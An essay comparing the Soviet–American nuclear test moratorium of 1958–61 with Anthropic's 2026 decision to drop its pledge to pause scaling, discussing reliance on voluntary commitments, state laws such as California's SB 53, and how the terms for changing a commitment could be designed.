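On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would announce any resumption in advance. He didn't say how far in advance. He also said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. His previous defence secretary, McElroy, had already ordered preparations for a small test series in early 1960 and a larger one by the middle of that year, according to *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*.

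France had made no promise. Its officials said in August 1959 that the Soviet announcement did not bind them, according to the newspaper report *French Bomb*. France then carried out four atmospheric tests in Algeria in 1960 and 1961, by the Nuclear Weapons Databook Project's count. France was a Western power, so Moscow could have argued that its condition had been met in February 1960. But in the same announcement Moscow had proposed a treaty only with the American and British governments, which suggests that it had those two in mind.

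Moscow did not use the French tests as a reason to resume testing at the time. *A-Test by France* reported that the Soviet delegate in Geneva did not mention the fourth test, in April 1961. Three weeks later he warned that further tests by France or any other NATO country might oblige the Soviet Union to resume, according to The Press' *Test Ban Talks* (1961). France did not test again until November.

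The moratorium ended when the Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, which it did on 1 September. The White House (1961) replied that Moscow was using a Berlin crisis of its own making as a pretext. The CIA (1961) judged that Berlin had almost certainly played a major role in the timing. Neither the United States nor Britain had tested during the moratorium. The Soviet Union also complained about France in its statement, but France had done nothing new since the warning in May.

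The Soviet Union carried out more than 40 tests in about two months, too many to have arranged in a few days. President Kennedy later said that the Soviets had been preparing in secret for many months while their diplomats were still negotiating. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Washington learned of the announcement through intelligence shortly before Moscow broadcast it. That was far too late for the United States to prepare its own tests.

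On 5 September 1961, Kennedy ordered nuclear tests to resume, but only "in the laboratory and underground, with no fallout". The United States did not start atmospheric tests until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union did.

### Preparation and notice

A notice period protects the other side only if it gives that side enough time to catch up. *The Atom* put the time needed to prepare a full American test series at 18 months. If one side has made no preparations and the other has secretly finished its own, three months' notice reduces the unprepared side's disadvantage from 18 months to 15. A side that can always be ready within three months loses nothing if it gets three months' notice, but it has to pay to stay that prepared throughout the moratorium.

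Staying ready is also hard to distinguish from planning to cheat. The United States ordered preparations during the moratorium too, and an outsider could not have told from the orders alone which government meant to use its preparations. A ban on preparation would have been difficult to verify because much of the work takes place in laboratories. The parties could instead have agreed on which preparations to allow and told each other about them.

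According to The Harvard Crimson's *The President's Speech*, Kennedy concluded that the United States could not risk another moratorium without inspections, and that scientists could not be expected to keep preparing for tests that might never happen. When he postponed some underground tests during talks in January 1963, Kennedy (1963) said in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* that the country would stay ready to test and had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium".

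The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963, required three months' notice of withdrawal. It allowed underground tests, so the weapons laboratories still had work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the United States stayed able to resume atmospheric testing promptly. People still remembered the Soviet Union's return to testing in 1961 when Gorbachev announced a moratorium in 1985, and it counted against his moratorium too.

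### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic described the safeguards for the next level, ASL-3, in some detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it hoped to know more by the time it needed them. Anthropic recalled in 2026 that it had also hoped governments would by then see the danger and help with measures that no company could manage alone.

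On 24 February 2026 the company removed the pledge in version 3.0. It divided the old policy's work among three kinds of document.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry now contain most of the demanding safeguards. For example, at the threshold for automated AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even states could not steal the model's weights and use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic will promote these recommendations but does not promise to follow them if other developers do not.

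Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the company's own goals, such as finding unconventional ways to protect its systems and keeping central records of all critical AI development so that AI can search them for signs of sabotage. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and will grade its own progress. It also says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it.

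Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe how dangerous Anthropic's models are and why the company thinks their benefits justify the risk. They also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally if these pose significant extra risks. A finding of high risk does not oblige anyone to stop.

Anthropic's main reason was that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

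Anthropic gave three further reasons: it could not determine from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, there was little political support in Washington for regulation, and some of the higher safeguards might be impossible without government help. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, but said this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

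The company revised the policy four more times by July.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Defines the AI research threshold more clearly; states that Anthropic may pause even where the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2, 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports; gives it approval over the reviewers and regular briefings |
| 3.3, 26 May | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons; changes when Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model |
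| 3.4, 8 July | Narrows the AI research threshold; requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction; guarantees fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

The April revision gave people outside management more power to check the company, but the July revision reduced the number of employees who could read everything. Anthropic said it made the July change because some of the information was sensitive and the company had grown. None of the revisions restored the pledge to pause.

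### Who had relied on it

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the second version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. The complaint is that Anthropic's staff encouraged people to expect more than the text guaranteed.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". He also shared an exchange in which the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the sceptic must not have read the policy. Mowshowitz, who reprinted the exchange, reports that Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy's lines were clear, not that they would never move. His words can be read that way, though few people would have understood them so.

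Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic had used the apparent firmness of its commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to make the case for voluntary promises when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He disagreed about regulation because he thought the voluntary policy was meant to make similar laws more likely. But he accepted that many employees, including him, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, which he said "merits criticism".

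The International Law Commission considers other parties' reliance on a declaration when judging whether a state has revoked it arbitrarily. A person who took a job at Anthropic or decided not to campaign for regulation because of the pledge has no comparable rule to invoke.

### Why drop it in February 2026?

The timing is grounds for suspicion. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching, within two years, capabilities that would probably have required ASL-4 or higher safeguards. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have those safeguards ready without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long expected such promises to fail, wrote that AI companies always break expensive safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due".

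Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on it. He thinks the old policy's design failed. The ASL-3 goal had worked well because it was ambitious but achievable, and it led many departments to cooperate on protecting models against misuse. The ASL-4 goals were so far out of reach that staff barely knew where to start. He also felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the higher thresholds. He compares the new goals to a runner's personal best and the old ones to a world record, and thinks people run faster when they try to beat their own time.

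Karnofsky argues that Anthropic should not have kept the pledge until it had to choose, because a last-minute change would have looked worse and the old policy was distorting the company's work every day. He also rejects waiting and then using the escape clause. In 2023 he had worked with METR on a model for such clauses, under which a company that went ahead because of its rivals would tell its employees, board and government that its work was no longer safe. He later came to doubt that anyone would respond. If no one did, using the clause might have taught other developers that they could drop a safety promise as soon as it became inconvenient.

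He doesn't think a pause by Anthropic alone would have worked either. He expects a long period in which the company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince outsiders that they are dangerous. He thinks a company that paused during that period would look alarmist, and that rivals close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity.

These are good reasons to doubt the original pledge, but they don't explain why the public heard about them so late. Thomas recalled that early discussion of something like version 3 was open to staff across the company by January 2025. That May, Anthropic was still calling its policy a public commitment. Outsiders could have been relying for more than a year on a promise Anthropic was thinking of replacing. Anthropic could have announced the review before knowing its outcome.

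Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's revision at first but came to view it more favourably. They considered three options: keep the pledge and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the third, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also noted that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard.

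They still thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since a worrying Risk Report would attract less attention than a broken promise. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some might use Anthropic's example to weaken theirs without adding anything in return. They added that if the real problem was that no company could act alone, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation. Amodei's proposals that autumn partly met that objection.

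Habryka and Mowshowitz agree with Anthropic more than the tone of the dispute suggests. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but wanted it held accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz was glad Anthropic announced the change before it had to break the pledge. He wants its staff to say they "intend" to do things rather than that they are "committed" to them. He also promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period when doing so substantially hurt the company. The six-week training delay Anthropic announced in November is a step in that direction, but probably too short to meet his test.

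The decision has continued to damage Anthropic's reputation. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns against. The organisers cited the dropped pledge, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed, as did accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster and presumably had other reasons.

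### When the law enforces a company's own words

Some American states now limit a company's ability to abandon its safety policy without telling the public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's thresholds and safeguards, but the law lets the company choose them.

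The company can also rewrite the framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

Under SB 53, a company therefore breaks the law if it ignores a rule in its own published framework, but it can lawfully replace the rule first and then do what the old one prohibited. The 30-day disclosure period starts when the company makes the change, so the public may learn about it only afterwards.

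New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a first violation can bring a fine of $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a limit that companies could not have changed. The state later dropped the ban when it amended the law to follow California's more closely, so RAISE, like California's law, mainly enforces the rules companies write for themselves.

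Such laws give companies a reason to write vaguely. A company that writes "We will test every model every three months" is provably in violation as soon as a test is a day late, but one that writes "we will test models regularly" rarely is. When OpenAI was accused of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, its defence depended on an ambiguity in its own framework. With a clearer rule, the company would have had to install the safeguards, change the rule before the release or admit a violation.

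Companies have little reason to fear the fine itself, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. A public finding that the company had broken its safety rules would probably do more damage. A company also has less reason to keep its rules vague if it is free to revise them, because it can correct a mistake in a precise rule the next month.

Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its obligations under laws such as SB 53. This lets it be more ambitious in the voluntary policy without risking a fine each time it falls short. It also means that the promises most people read about may not be the ones California can enforce. But the voluntary policy isn't entirely outside the law, because SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk,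 wherever the company makes them.

### Choosing the exit terms

A party that wants to stay free to change or withdraw its commitment can still say how it will do so. Past commitments differ widely on this.

| Commitment | Notice of a change | Reasons | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test suspension, 1959 | None promised | Western tests would end the pledge | Soviet government |
| American test suspension from 1960 | Before any test, with no minimum period | None required | President |
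| New START treaty | Three months | Extraordinary events | Withdrawing government |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | New text published by the day it takes effect | Change log records the differences | Board, after consulting the Trust |
| Framework under SB 53 | None; new text within 30 days afterwards | Published justification | The company |

Putin's New START offer would fit near the top of the table, since he promised neither notice nor a fixed procedure.

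The right notice period depends on what the addressee would do differently if it knew the commitment was going to change or end. A rival that had paused a training run because of the promise might need a few weeks to restart, so 60 days could be enough, while a government that had delayed legislation might need a year. The maker should also give notice before it starts preparing to leave, or at least before it finishes, because a warning helps little once preparations are complete, as the Soviet Union showed. An exception for emergencies is reasonable if the maker has to explain the emergency publicly.

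Requiring someone else's approval to change or withdraw a commitment helps most when that person isn't under the same pressure to do so. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them. The board has to consult the Trust but can overrule it. Since April the Trust has had to approve outside reviewers, and Anthropic could also require the Trust's approval for any change that weakens a safeguard.

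The maker should also say which parts of the commitment still apply. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, it kept the ASL-3 protections, so nobody who depended on those was worse off. A company could go further and apply a weaker rule only to models it starts training after the announcement. People who had relied on the old rule would then know that it still covered models already in training.

### Telling a revision from a retreat

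Observers can check whether the stated reason is older than the decision. In 1961 Moscow cited Berlin as its reason, but it had been preparing the tests for months. The events of that August could not have caused those preparations, though tension over Berlin dated from 1958 and may have influenced them. Karnofsky acknowledged that the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news and wrote that the change was mainly about flaws in the design. Anthropic did have newer evidence on one point, because a large laboratory trial had failed to settle how much its models could help someone make a biological weapon.

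Observers can also look at what else the maker changes. Suppose an observer thinks a maker is equally likely to be retreating under pressure or revising in good faith. Suppose also that 80 percent of retreating makers drop a promise just before it becomes burdensome, and that 40 percent of honest makers do the same, perhaps because people examine a promise more closely when they are about to need it. If the maker drops its promise at that point, the probability that it is retreating rises from 50 to 67 percent. If it also accepts a burdensome new restriction within the year, which 20 percent of retreating makers and 50 percent of honest ones would do, the probability falls to 44 percent.

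Anthropic's record partly supports both explanations, that it was escaping its promises and that it was replacing bad promises with better ones. It narrowed its ASL-3 security standard about a week before it had to comply, and dropped the pledge to pause as the next thresholds approached. But it also gave the Trust new powers, gave METR's evaluators access and delayed a training run.

A company or state that makes a commitment can make later changes easier to judge by listing in advance the evidence that would lead it to loosen or tighten the commitment. Karnofsky has a private document on when he thinks a company should pause alone, and wrote that he might adapt it for publication. If Anthropic adopted and published such a list, its rivals and critics could check its next revision against the list.
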